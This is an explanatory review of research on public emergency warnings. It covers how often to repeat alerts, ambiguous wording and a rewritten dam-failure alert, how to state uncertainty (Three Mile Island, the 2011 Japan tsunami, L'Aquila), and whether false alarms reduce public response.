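Mileti and O'Brien published the research in 1992 as *Warnings during Disaster: Normalizing Communicated Risk*. People normalise a risk when they start to treat it as an ordinary part of life. Someone whose house survived the main earthquake may expect it to survive the aftershocks too. Each mild aftershock seems to confirm this, so officials who repeat the warning have to persuade people whose own experience suggests they are safe. Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of experience. Mileti and Sorensen list one in which people with more experience of a hazard responded more to warnings, and three in which they responded less.

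The National Academies cite the aftershock research to support the advice that updates should tell people experts agree on the protective action, even while the details of the hazard are changing. Otherwise, a resident who hears a new estimate of the size of the next aftershock might conclude that the experts do not know what people should do.

### Phone messages in South Korea

During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Korean authorities repeated phone messages far more than a flood would require. Yeon, Kwak and Chung (2022), in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*, collected 41,569 messages about the virus sent between 3 February and 13 December 2020. Authorities were sending nearly 50 times as many phone messages as the year before.

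The researchers labelled 800 messages by hand and used them to train a computer model to sort the rest into two categories, which could overlap. "Warning" messages reported new cases in the recipient's area and the places those patients had visited, while "guidance" messages gave general advice such as wearing a mask and washing hands. The researchers then compared the number of messages each week with foot traffic estimated from mobile phone data.

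In four of the five cities studied, people moved around less in weeks with more messages about local cases. The correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The exception was Daegu, which had 7,192 confirmed cases, more than three times as many as the other four cities combined. The first wave overwhelmed officials there, and residents received only 89 messages about local cases in 45 weeks. Messages with general advice had no statistically significant correlation with foot traffic in any of the five cities.

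For Ulsan, a city of about 1.15 million people, Yeon and colleagues built a statistical model that included both kinds of message and the number of news articles. Foot traffic was again lower when there were more local case reports, and general advice again made no significant difference. They concluded that advice about masks and similar precautions had been essential at first but lost its effect through repetition.

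That explanation is plausible, but their data do not establish it. The researchers counted messages but did not measure whether people responded less to the tenth message about masks than to the first. Foot traffic is also a poor measure of whether people followed the advice, since someone can wear a mask and still go shopping. The researchers also chose Ulsan partly because its messages contained very little repetition, which makes it poorly suited to studying the effects of repetition.

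The finding about local case reports is also uncertain, because officials sent more of these reports when infections rose, and people may have stayed home because of the infections rather than the reports. There are also reasons for caution about the model. In Ulsan, the number of news articles had almost no correlation with foot traffic on its own (0.04), but in the model it became the strongest influence of the three. Two of the four measures of the model's fit also missed their recommended values.

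The study gives some support for sending new local information rather than repeating general advice. The messages also became less effective during the year. People were getting used to both the messages and the virus, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed to the decline.

### What too many messages cost

Habituation is a decline in attention to something people have encountered many times. Unlike the effect of false alarms, it can happen even when every warning is true. Mileti and Sorensen list five studies in which habituation was associated with less response to warnings. They also mention that people in large cities sometimes ignore sirens.

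Some people switch the messages off, as some had in Kerr County in 2025. This is worse than habituation, because they will not receive even the unusual message that someone who has stopped paying attention may still notice.

Even if each message leads very few people to switch off alerts, the losses add up. Ulsan residents received 698 messages about COVID-19 in 45 weeks, or about two a day. If one resident in 1,000 had switched them off after each message, half the city would have been unreachable by the end of that period. That rate is hypothetical, and the data Yeon and colleagues used doesn't record how many people opted out. But an official may not notice losing 0.1 per cent of recipients with one more message, and those people would also miss later warnings about typhoons and fires. The Korean ministry in charge of the system eventually restricted general health advice and other unnecessary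 content, and banned messages at midnight.

Targeting messages more precisely would reduce the number that people receive unnecessarily, but more people in danger may miss them. In research by Gonzales that the National Academies describe, fewer people outside the danger area received a message when only the phone masts inside it transmitted. When neighbouring masts transmitted too, fewer people inside the area missed the message, at least in urban and mixed areas. In a tornado, a missed message can kill someone, while an unneeded one usually causes only a moment of annoyance. Annoyance is the larger concern with daily messages about handwashing.

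Repetition also spreads contradictory versions of a warning. Parker, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told the National Academies that people forward messages to others outside the intended zone. Someone who should shelter indoors may then get a message telling them to evacuate. A message is safer to forward if it names the place and time it applies to.

Officials can contradict themselves simply because they have learned more. In 1979 a train derailed in Mississauga, Canada, and officials evacuated 225,000 people. At first they could not find out which chemicals the train was carrying, and when they found the cargo list they were unsure whether it was accurate. They ordered up to 14 separate evacuations as new information came in. A resident who heard only the third and ninth orders could reasonably have thought that one of them was wrong. Mileti and Sorensen recommend that each update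 repeat what officials last said, then state what has changed and why.

### How often to repeat a warning

Mileti and Sorensen gave no formula for how often to repeat a warning, and nobody has since measured a best interval that would suit both a flash flood and a pandemic. They cautioned that in a long emergency, constantly repeating a message with nothing new in it may eventually do harm. Officials should repeat warnings most often at the start, less often after the initial period, and more often again if the danger changes.

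A fuller first message may also reduce the need for repetition. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) tested messages with different amounts of information and found that longer ones made people less inclined to search for confirmation. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and a longer text doesn't help someone who is asleep. But it could save time for people who would otherwise wait for a second message to answer questions left open by the first.

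In a flood that lasts one night, officials have good reason to keep resending the warning until people have left, using channels that fail for different reasons. Repeated messages may annoy those who have already left, but this does little harm. Updates should keep the instruction in the same words while it still applies, so that people can immediately tell what is new. In an emergency that lasts for months, officials should save phone messages for changes that affect the people who receive them, and put standing advice on posters and websites, where it doesn't give people a reason to switch off alerts.

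## Ambiguous warnings: what a message must say

A warning is ambiguous if people can reasonably read it in more than one way, and uncertain if officials do not know whether, when or how badly the danger will strike. An official who announces "We do not know whether the wave will reach us, but everyone should leave now" is uncertain about the wave but clear about what to do. A warning can also leave little doubt about the danger but be ambiguous about what to do. In September 2013, loudspeakers along Boulder Creek in Colorado announced that a flash flood was imminent and told people to "proceed to higher ground". When researchers asked residents how far above the creek that meant, the answers ranged from 0 to 500 feet.

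Officials need time during an emergency to reduce uncertainty, but they can remove most ambiguity beforehand. A county can write flood warning templates years in advance, leaving only the place and time to fill in.

### How people misread short warnings

For *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (2014), Bean, Liu and colleagues collected the Boulder answers by telephone at least nine months after the flood. They asked 50 people in Denver to read aloud test messages about a radiological emergency and then discuss them in groups. Many of the misreadings came from attempts to fit messages into the old 90-character limit.

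The standard phrase "in this area" is unclear about where the danger is and who is at risk. In Boulder, 29 per cent of those who received the phone warning thought it probably did not apply to them. Some may have been right, because phone masts also reach people outside the flooded area. Bean and colleagues point out that people who receive such messages when they are not at risk may learn to assume that "this area" means somewhere else.

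The only time given in the standard message was when the warning expired. One reader in Denver thought this meant the radiation would no longer be a concern after 9 p.m. Others complained that they could not tell when the message had been sent. Even "leave immediately", which the Boulder loudspeakers also broadcast, was ambiguous. About half of those asked thought the water would reach them at once, but 28 per cent thought they had more than ten minutes.

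Instructions caused the most dangerous confusion. Of the Boulder residents who gave a height for "higher ground", 61 per cent said ten feet or less. In Denver some readers did not know whether "shelter" meant staying indoors, going down to the basement or driving to a public building. One test message dropped the word "take" to save space and read "Denver PD Shelter now", which some readers took to mean a shelter run by the police. Abbreviations also made it unclear who had sent the message. "US DHS", for the Department of Homeland Security, reminded one mother of a label on meat.

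### Watch, advisory and warning

A message can also be ambiguous about how strong its claim is. The US National Weather Service uses "warning" more narrowly than researchers do. A tornado watch means the weather could produce tornadoes, and a tornado warning means someone has seen one or radar indicates one. An advisory covers less serious weather that can still cause trouble, such as light snow on roads.

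The everyday meanings of "watch", "warning" and "advisory" don't show which is most urgent. "Watch out!" is more urgent than "be warned", and "advisory" could suggest almost any level of urgency. One of the Denver readers knew that the categories were ranked but could not say where "warning" came. People should prepare during a watch and act during a warning, so someone who confuses the two may spend the last ten minutes looking for a torch when they should be acting.

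In 2021 the Weather Service announced a plan to replace "advisory" with plain-language headlines. Better labels would help, but an instruction such as "Go to your basement now" helps more, because people can follow it without knowing the warning's category.

### The five items and a rewritten alert

The National Academies list five items that a warning should contain: the source, the hazard and its consequences, the location, the time, and guidance on what to do. They also list five elements of style: clarity, specificity, accuracy, certainty and consistency. *What it Takes to Get Passed On*, a study of official messages after the Boston Marathon bombing, reports that warning scholars regard content and style as the strongest influences on whether people act. That is a strong claim, since people also need the means to act, such as a car to evacuate in. But officials control the wording, and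 they can rarely change much else during an emergency.

If a dam above a small town were in danger of failing, an alert in the old 90-character format might read, "Flood warning this area til 9:00 PM MDT. Go to higher ground. ACSO".

| Item | Original | What the reader cannot tell | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ACSO | Who sent it | Alder County Sheriff |
| Hazard and consequences | Flood warning | Whether to expect a wet cellar or a wall of water | Alder Creek dam may fail tonight. If it does, water deep enough to carry off cars will come |
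| Location | this area | Whether it includes their street | between the creek and Station Road |
| Time | til 9:00 PM MDT | Whether the danger starts or ends at nine | the water will reach Millbrook within 20 minutes |
| Guidance | Go to higher ground | How high, and how to get there | Leave now. Walk uphill past Station Road |

The new message reads: "Alder County Sheriff: Alder Creek dam may fail tonight. If it does, water deep enough to carry off cars will reach Millbrook within 20 minutes. If you are between the creek and Station Road, leave now. Walk uphill past Station Road and stay there until we send an all-clear. Everyone else can stay home. Next message at 9:30 PM." It has about 330 characters, so it fits the current limit of 360.

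Checked against the elements of style, the new text is clear because it has no abbreviations or technical terms, and specific because it names a road, so residents can tell which side they are on. It says the dam "may" fail, but it is certain about the action and doesn't tell residents they "may wish to consider" leaving. To be consistent, the 9:30 message should repeat the boundary or explain why the sheriff has moved it.

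Accuracy is harder to achieve, and it matters more in the rewritten warning. If the engineers have misjudged the flood and the water crosses Station Road, the sheriff will have told people in its path to stay home. The original warning was too vague to be wrong in this way. Officials should therefore draw the boundary generously, at a road that is easy to recognise, even if it lies somewhat beyond the expected edge of the water.

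Donner, Rodriguez and Diaz argue in *Public Warning Response Following Tornadoes in New Orleans, LA, and Springfield, MO* that many warnings fail because the risk is "too uncertain and abstract". Better wording can fix only the abstraction. If a sheriff says that cars could float away when a dam fails, people can picture what would happen to them, even though the dam is no more or less likely to fail.

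### Which items matter most

Bean and colleagues tested the items in an online experiment in which 468 people read a hypothetical warning of a radiological emergency. One group read the full text of about 1,380 characters, and each of the others read a version with one item missing. Participants rated how well they understood the message, how much danger they felt, and how likely they were to look for more information before acting. The table gives the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole experiment. A high figure in the last column is bad because it means more milling.

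| Version | Understood what to do | Understood the risk | Felt personally at risk | Would search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full message | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No guidance | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |

When a message left out guidance, far fewer people felt they knew what to do, and more intended to search for information. When it left out a description of the hazard, fewer understood the risk or felt that it concerned them. Leaving out the location, time or source made no statistically significant difference to these four outcomes.

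Officials still need to include the location in a warning. More than a quarter of the people who received the real Boulder warning doubted that it was for them, whereas people in an experiment have little reason to wonder whether an imaginary cloud of radiation will reach them. Information about timing also mattered more in Boulder, where residents who had been told more about when the flood would come reported that they had started avoiding flood areas sooner.

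The experiment in *Tornado warning guidance and graphics* supports the finding about guidance. People who received instructions on how to protect themselves understood the warning better and found it easier to decide what to do. They were also more confident that they could follow the instructions and that doing so would keep them safe.

### How long, and in what order

To test the effect of message length, Bean and colleagues compared four radiological warnings in a laboratory study of 155 people. The share of people who scored above the median for understanding was 33 per cent with the standard 90-character text, 44 per cent with an improved 90-character text, 43 per cent with a 140-character text and 80 per cent with a 1,380-character text. Between 52 and 54 per cent of those who received the three short texts had a high intention to search for more information before acting, compared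 with 29 per cent for the long text.

Longer warnings helped most when people knew little about the hazard. In further online experiments, 51 per cent of participants scored above the median for understanding after a 90-character tsunami warning, but only 28 per cent did after a radiological one. With 1,380-character warnings, the figures were 74 and 62 per cent. Most people have some idea that they should get away from a tsunami, but few know what to do about radiation, and 90 characters is too short to explain it.

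Some people in the focus groups said they did not want to read 1,380 characters during an emergency. START, the University of Maryland research consortium that ran both projects, reports in *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety* that in later experiments, 280-character messages did better than those of 90 or 140 characters for understanding, belief and the intention to comply. The National Academies also mention research in which people under stress read only a few words of a phone warning and were unlikely to open a link. The most important words should therefore come early, however long the message is.

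The research is less clear about which words those are. Among six versions of a 90-character message, the one that began with the source and the guidance did best, but its advantage was small and not statistically significant at the usual level. Readers of the 1,380-character version disliked that order because they had to read a long list of instructions before learning what had happened. For 280 characters, START recommended source, hazard, location, time and guidance. Other results also changed between the two rounds. A map marking the reader's own position helped with 90 characters but not with 280, and local agencies seemed the best source at first and well-known federal ones later. Officials can rely on the finding that a message needs guidance and a reason for it, but they have little reason to insist on a particular order.

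Participants in all these experiments rated their own understanding, but people can be sure they understood a message and still be wrong. Someone who thinks "higher ground" means five feet up the bank would score as high as someone who thinks it means the hills. A better test would ask people to mark on a map where they would go.

### How likely is "likely"?

Forecasters often express uncertainty in words, which adds ambiguity to the forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, what probabilities they thought sentences with such terms conveyed. Readers tended to give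 figures closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, for both "very likely" and "very unlikely". Their answers were closer to the definitions when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

The study was about climate science, and its participants did not have to decide whether to leave home. But the problem is probably worse in an emergency, because a county sheriff has no published table defining terms such as "may". In the rewritten alert, "may fail tonight" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. If the engineers have an estimate, the sheriff could write "has about a 1 in 5 chance of failing tonight". Some people might still misunderstand the alert, but they would all be given the same probability.

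### Three Mile Island: which explosion?

The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. For the next four days, the plant's managers, officials and the public were unsure how serious it was, according to the President's Commission on the accident. On 30 March the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and people within ten miles to stay indoors with their windows closed. More than 100,000 people left, according to *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on ETHW, a website about the history of engineering.

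The advice was specific about who should leave and from where, but much less clear about the danger. Radiation harms a foetus or a small child more than an adult, which is a good reason to move pregnant women and small children first. A father who did not know this could reasonably wonder why the air was unsafe for his four-year-old but safe for his seven-year-old. Many of those who left may have done so as a precaution because the instruction came without an explanation.

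The next day, news outlets reported that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Engineers meant a chemical explosion, which could damage the steel vessel around the fuel. Some people who heard "hydrogen" and "explosion" in news about a nuclear plant thought of a hydrogen bomb. A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, and one sentence explaining this could have ruled out that interpretation.

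The forecast was also wrong. Four weeks later, Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials told Congress that there had been no danger of any hydrogen explosion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island*. Clearer wording would have spared people the fear of a nuclear blast but not the fear of a chemical one. By then many people were unwilling to accept corrections. Pell (2020), in *Three Mile Island and lessons in crisis communication*, blames the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, for early blunders that created mistrust and let misinformation spread.

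### Japan: a precise figure that was too low

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, forecasting waves of 6 metres for Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. The agency's rapid method had estimated the magnitude at 7.9, but it was 9.0. In many places the waves were far higher than forecast. Twenty-eight minutes after the earthquake, the agency raised its forecasts to at least 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. By then, many people could not get new information because the power was out.

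The figure "3 metres" was clear, and someone who lived behind a 10-metre sea wall could conclude from it that the wall would hold. But the figure didn't show how little the agency could know after three minutes. In 2013 the agency changed its procedure so that, if an earthquake is too large to measure quickly, the first warning describes the expected tsunami as "huge" or "high", without a number.

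This looks like the opposite of what Budescu's findings recommend because the two cases differ. The IPCC has an estimate and loses some of its precision by turning it into a word. The Japanese forecasters did not yet have a reliable estimate, and giving a single number made it seem that they did. A range, or a plain statement that the wave could be higher than any sea wall, would also have been honest. Specific wording is valuable for places and actions, which officials can state exactly from the start, but risky for the size of a danger they are still measuring.

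### L'Aquila: reassurance before an earthquake

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. A local technician alarmed people by claiming he could predict larger ones from radon gas, a method seismologists did not accept. On 31 March a government commission of experts met in the city. Its scientists thought a major earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule one out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were discharging energy. He also agreed when the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine.

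The reasoning was wrong because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so small tremors cannot use up the energy of a large one. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in the area customarily went outdoors after a tremor. Relatives of the dead testified that the reassurance had led some to stay inside that night, despite tremors a few hours earlier.

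A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter in 2012. On appeal, judges acquitted the other six and reduced his sentence, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015. The families complained about the reassurance, though people often describe the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

Residents had heard a man without scientific support predict disaster, officials tell them to relax, and experts conclude that a large earthquake was improbable but possible. Only the experts' conclusion fairly described the evidence, and it didn't tell residents what to do. Officials who wanted to calm people about the radon predictions could have given an unambiguous message without promising safety: "We cannot predict earthquakes. A large one is unlikely this week, but we cannot rule it out. If you live in an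 old stone house, go outside after any strong tremor, as your families have always done."

### Should officials sound certain?

The National Academies repeat advice that officials should state the facts "authoritatively, confidently, and with certainty", even when parts of the situation are unclear. A hesitant instruction can lead people to look for a firmer one, and in a fast flood they may not have time to find it.

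Critics reply that people lose trust in a confident source when its forecast fails. The National Academies' own chapter gives them support, warning that people may disregard a message, or stop believing its source, if they suspect they are not getting the whole truth. L'Aquila is the extreme example, because the confident statement there was a reassurance, and people who believed it had no chance to correct their mistake.

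Officials can avoid most of the conflict by being firm about the action and open about the uncertainty in the forecast. The sheriff in the invented example can be certain that people below the dam should leave, because it might fail. Similarly, the advice drawn from the aftershock research is to stress agreement on the action while estimates change.

There is some evidence that admitting uncertainty does little damage to trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Telling readers that a figure was uncertain reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range had little effect. The figures concerned subjects such as unemployment and migration, so the experiments cannot show how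 frightened people would react to a range in an emergency. Other researchers have tested whether numerical forecasts keep people's trust after false alarms.

None of these experiments tested how people in an emergency respond to a firm instruction combined with an openly uncertain forecast. The combination also fails when officials do not know what people should do. At Three Mile Island they were unsure whether to evacuate, and a confident order would have implied knowledge they did not have. In such cases, the best they can do is give a conditional instruction, such as "If you can't reach the hill by 9:30, go to the top floor", and say when the next message will come.

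## False alarms and whether they teach people to ignore warnings

If a sheriff evacuates a town whenever the dam above it has a 1 in 5 chance of failing, the dam will hold after about four out of five evacuations. A warning is a false alarm if the danger never comes, and the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. Officials worry that people who have lived through false alarms will respond less to the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Mileti and Sorensen considered it unproven in 1990, and later studies have had conflicting results.

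### Why early warnings are often false

Forecasters know less about a storm an hour ahead than five minutes ahead, so early warnings have to cover places the storm may miss and storms that may weaken. If forecasters wait for firmer evidence, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more dangers.

US forecasters warn of about seven in ten tornadoes, and about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). If each correct warning covers one tornado, there are roughly 70 correct warnings, 30 misses and 210 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes.

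Forecasters can change the balance between false alarms and missed tornadoes without improving their science. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". False alarms fell, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

A correct warning can also seem like a false alarm if it comes early. When no tornado appears soon after a warning, people may conclude that none is coming. Black and Ashley (2011) mention this as a possible reason why tornado deaths stop falling once lead times exceed about 15 minutes.

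### When a warning is worth the risk of a false alarm

Suppose that leaving home does a household 1 unit of harm, counting fuel, lost wages and trouble, and that staying through a flood would do it 20 units.

| | The flood comes | The flood does not come |
|---|---|---|
| The household leaves | 1 | 1 |
| The household stays | 20 | 0 |

If the probability of a flood is p, leaving costs 1 and staying costs 20p on average. Officials should therefore warn the household if 20p is greater than 1, which means if p is above 5 per cent. In general, for a cost of acting C and an avoidable loss L, the rule is:

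warn if p × L > C, or equivalently if p > C/L

A warning at a probability of 10 per cent easily passes this test, even though nine in ten such warnings will be false. A household that leaves after each of ten such warnings pays 10 in total and, on average, avoids one loss of 20.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses the same rule to explain why people panic when there is no danger. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold, since some noises are much more likely to be lions. An office that warns whenever the chance of danger is at least 5 per cent should also have a false alarm ratio below 95 per cent, because some of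 the dangers it warns about are nearly certain.

The cry-wolf effect adds a cost to the rule. Suppose that after each false alarm, one in 20 of the people who would have left ignores the next real warning. The average household then loses a twentieth of 20, or 1 unit, for every false alarm. A false alarm happens with probability 1 − p, so the rule becomes:

20p > 1 + (1 − p), which gives p > 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent

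The threshold has almost doubled, but a 10 per cent chance of a flood still justifies a warning. Officials would be right to wait until a flood was more likely than not only if each false alarm did 18 units of damage to trust, nearly as much as the damage from the flood itself. Missed floods can also damage trust. If each one did 5 units of damage, the threshold would fall to 2/26, or 7.7 per cent.

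These figures depend on the assumption that leaving makes a household completely safe. If leaving prevented only half the loss, the basic threshold would be 10 per cent instead of 5. The figures also depend on officials knowing the probability and having to decide now, without waiting for better information. The remaining assumptions are that every household faces the same costs, that deaths and lost wages can be measured on the same scale, and that the tenth false alarm damages trust as much as the first.

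When a warning covers many people, the time they spend acting on it can add up to a large total. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. Those warnings covered whole counties. The Weather Service now outlines the threatened area on a map instead, so fewer people lose time to each false alarm.

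Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied the same kind of calculation to volcanoes. They estimated that a forecasting model could have reduced losses from the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan, which killed 63 people, by about 90 per cent despite 40 false alarms. Closing hiking trails does little harm compared with the loss of lives. However, the test included only one eruption and assumed that officials would act on the forecasts in time. Ardid and colleagues support more cautious thresholds only if officials can maintain public trust and compliance, and the cry-wolf dispute is about whether false alarms erode both.

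### How false alarms could change people's minds

Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, describes two reasons people might stop obeying evacuation orders. Evacuating may exhaust them, or each false alarm may lower their estimate of how likely the next order is to be right, which Harvey regards as a rational calculation.

Suppose a resident thinks the first evacuation order has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and after k false alarms in a row puts the chance for the next one at 1/(k + 2). If leaving is one-twentieth as bad for her as the harm it would prevent, her threshold for leaving is 5 per cent, and her estimate falls to that after 18 false alarms. If leaving is a quarter as bad, her threshold is 25 per cent, and she reaches it after two. If people reason like this, a cry-wolf effect should appear much sooner for evacuations than for warnings that only require going down to the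 basement.

Harvey mentions reports of "evacuation fatigue" before wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides, in which people received several false evacuation orders, ignored the next one and died. These reports are weak evidence that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, because some of the victims might have stayed even if every earlier order had been right.

### Do people respond less after false alarms?

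At a homeland security conference in January 2008, Mileti listed the cry-wolf effect as one of three myths about warnings (*Risk Communications and Public Warnings*, 2008). He said that people still respond to warnings after false alarms, and that false alarms can even be productive if officials explain them. In his view, people fail to respond because warnings are badly worded or delivered. He made an exception for sirens that sound often, for example in tests.

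Much of the older research supports him. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, cite Dow and Cutter's 1998 work on hurricanes among the studies that found no false alarm effect. But people have days to watch a hurricane forecast change, and they may judge a false alarm less harshly when they have seen the storm turn away.

Simmons and Sutter reached the opposite conclusion in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared tornado casualties from 1986 onward in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after allowing for factors such as tornado strength and lead time. Trainor and colleagues put the increase at 29 to 40 per cent.

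That is a large effect, but casualty records do not show whether anyone ignored a warning. The Southeast has many short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to forecast, and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. So unless the statistical controls fully account for these differences, false alarms and deaths could both be common there without one causing the other.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. Because missed tornadoes also lowered trust, forecasters cannot protect it simply by warning less often. However, the study measured people's responses to hypothetical tornadoes.

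Two surveys asked people what they had actually done, and compared the answers with the false alarm ratio in their county.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 people, by landline, after 17 weather events in 2008–2010 | More than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states, online, in 2016 |
| Action they reported | Response to an event within about the past month | Response to a past tornado warning |
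| How common they thought false alarms were | 65% chose 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10 | Average of 39 on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Actual county ratio | Above 50% in most areas | Average of 87 to 88% |
| Odds of acting where the ratio was 10 points higher | 18% lower | No significant difference |

The 18 per cent comes from a coefficient of −0.020 per percentage point in Trainor and colleagues' statistical model. If 60 per cent of people act in a county with a false alarm ratio of 50 per cent, the model predicts that 48 per cent would act in an otherwise similar county with a ratio of 75 per cent. The effect on taking shelter was larger, with odds 39 per cent lower for every 10-point increase in the ratio.

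Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result. Only 11 per cent of the households sampled took part, and 31 per cent of participants were over 65, compared with 13 per cent of the population in those counties. The 804 participants had at most 17 different county false alarm ratios among them, so other differences between those counties could have produced the pattern. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting about as much as a false alarm ratio 38 points higher did.

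The survey by Lim and colleagues has different weaknesses. Participants were recalling a tornado that could have happened years earlier. Their counties had also received only about 12 or 13 tornado warnings each in five years, so a single tornado could change a county's false alarm ratio by about 8 percentage points. Both problems make the measurements noisy, which can cause a survey to miss a real effect.

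Even so, both surveys may be compatible with a small cry-wolf effect, although Lim and colleagues' data also fit no effect. Within their survey's margins of error, the odds of acting could be as much as about 6 per cent lower for every 10 points. Trainor and colleagues' estimate could be as small as 7 per cent, or smaller if the calculation allowed for the shared county ratios.

Suppose a county has had nine false alarms in 12 warnings and half its residents respond. One more raises the false alarm ratio from 75 to 77 per cent. On Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, about one in 50 of those who would have responded would no longer do so. On their estimate for sheltering, it would be about one in 20, which is the loss assumed in the flood example. Lim and colleagues' data suggest fewer than one in 150. For tornadoes, then, the flood example probably gives a high estimate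 of the trust lost before the next disaster, though a loss that lasted through several disasters would do more harm.

### What people count as a false alarm

After allowing for other factors, neither survey found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios believed they had more false alarms. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, the correlation between the actual ratio and people's impression of it was close to zero. This is evidence against the simplest version of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice that warnings are false and stop responding. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, the actual ratio predicted whether people acted, but their impression of it did not. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common took slightly more protective action.

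People seemed to underestimate the false alarm ratio, although most households in a warned area see no tornado even when the warning counts as correct. The Weather Service counts a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the area while the warning is in force. People may take a violent thunderstorm as proof that the warning was right, and no official tells them afterwards that the warning was false. The comparison with the actual ratio is also inexact, because both surveys asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings was false.

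When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, including mistakes and lies. Almost 7 per cent mentioned siren tests or malfunctions. People with more trust in their local forecasters thought false alarms were less common.

In the survey by Lim and colleagues, people reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but not more anger. About 58 per cent said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent said that they would second-guess them. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and people often agree with whatever statement a survey gives them.

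How people interpret a near miss may matter more than whether a forecaster would call the warning false. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied events that could easily have become disasters but by chance did not. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

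If a hurricane turns away at the last moment, one family may conclude that its house is safe and another that it was lucky. Officials can encourage families to think they were lucky by explaining how close the storm came, which is one way to make a false alarm productive in Mileti's sense. They should not call the storm a near miss if it was never likely to hit, because that would be misleading.

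### Stating the probability

A warning that simply says a tornado is coming seems wrong if none arrives, but a forecast of a 10 per cent chance does not, because nine times in ten there should be no tornado. People can also check such forecasts over time. If a forecaster gives each of 100 storms a 10 per cent chance of producing a tornado, about ten of them should produce one.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. Over many trials, participants received a forecast and a recommendation, then decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the recommendation was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no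 significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions and compliance with the recommendations.

The experiment shows that a cry-wolf effect can occur when people see the outcome of every warning and have only their score at stake. In real evacuations, residents who are told to leave also worry about travel costs, dangerous roads and looting, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

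PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments with similar results for tornadoes. People who received probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better, and trusted the forecast more, than people who saw only an outline of the warned area. However, colour-coding caused several misunderstandings.

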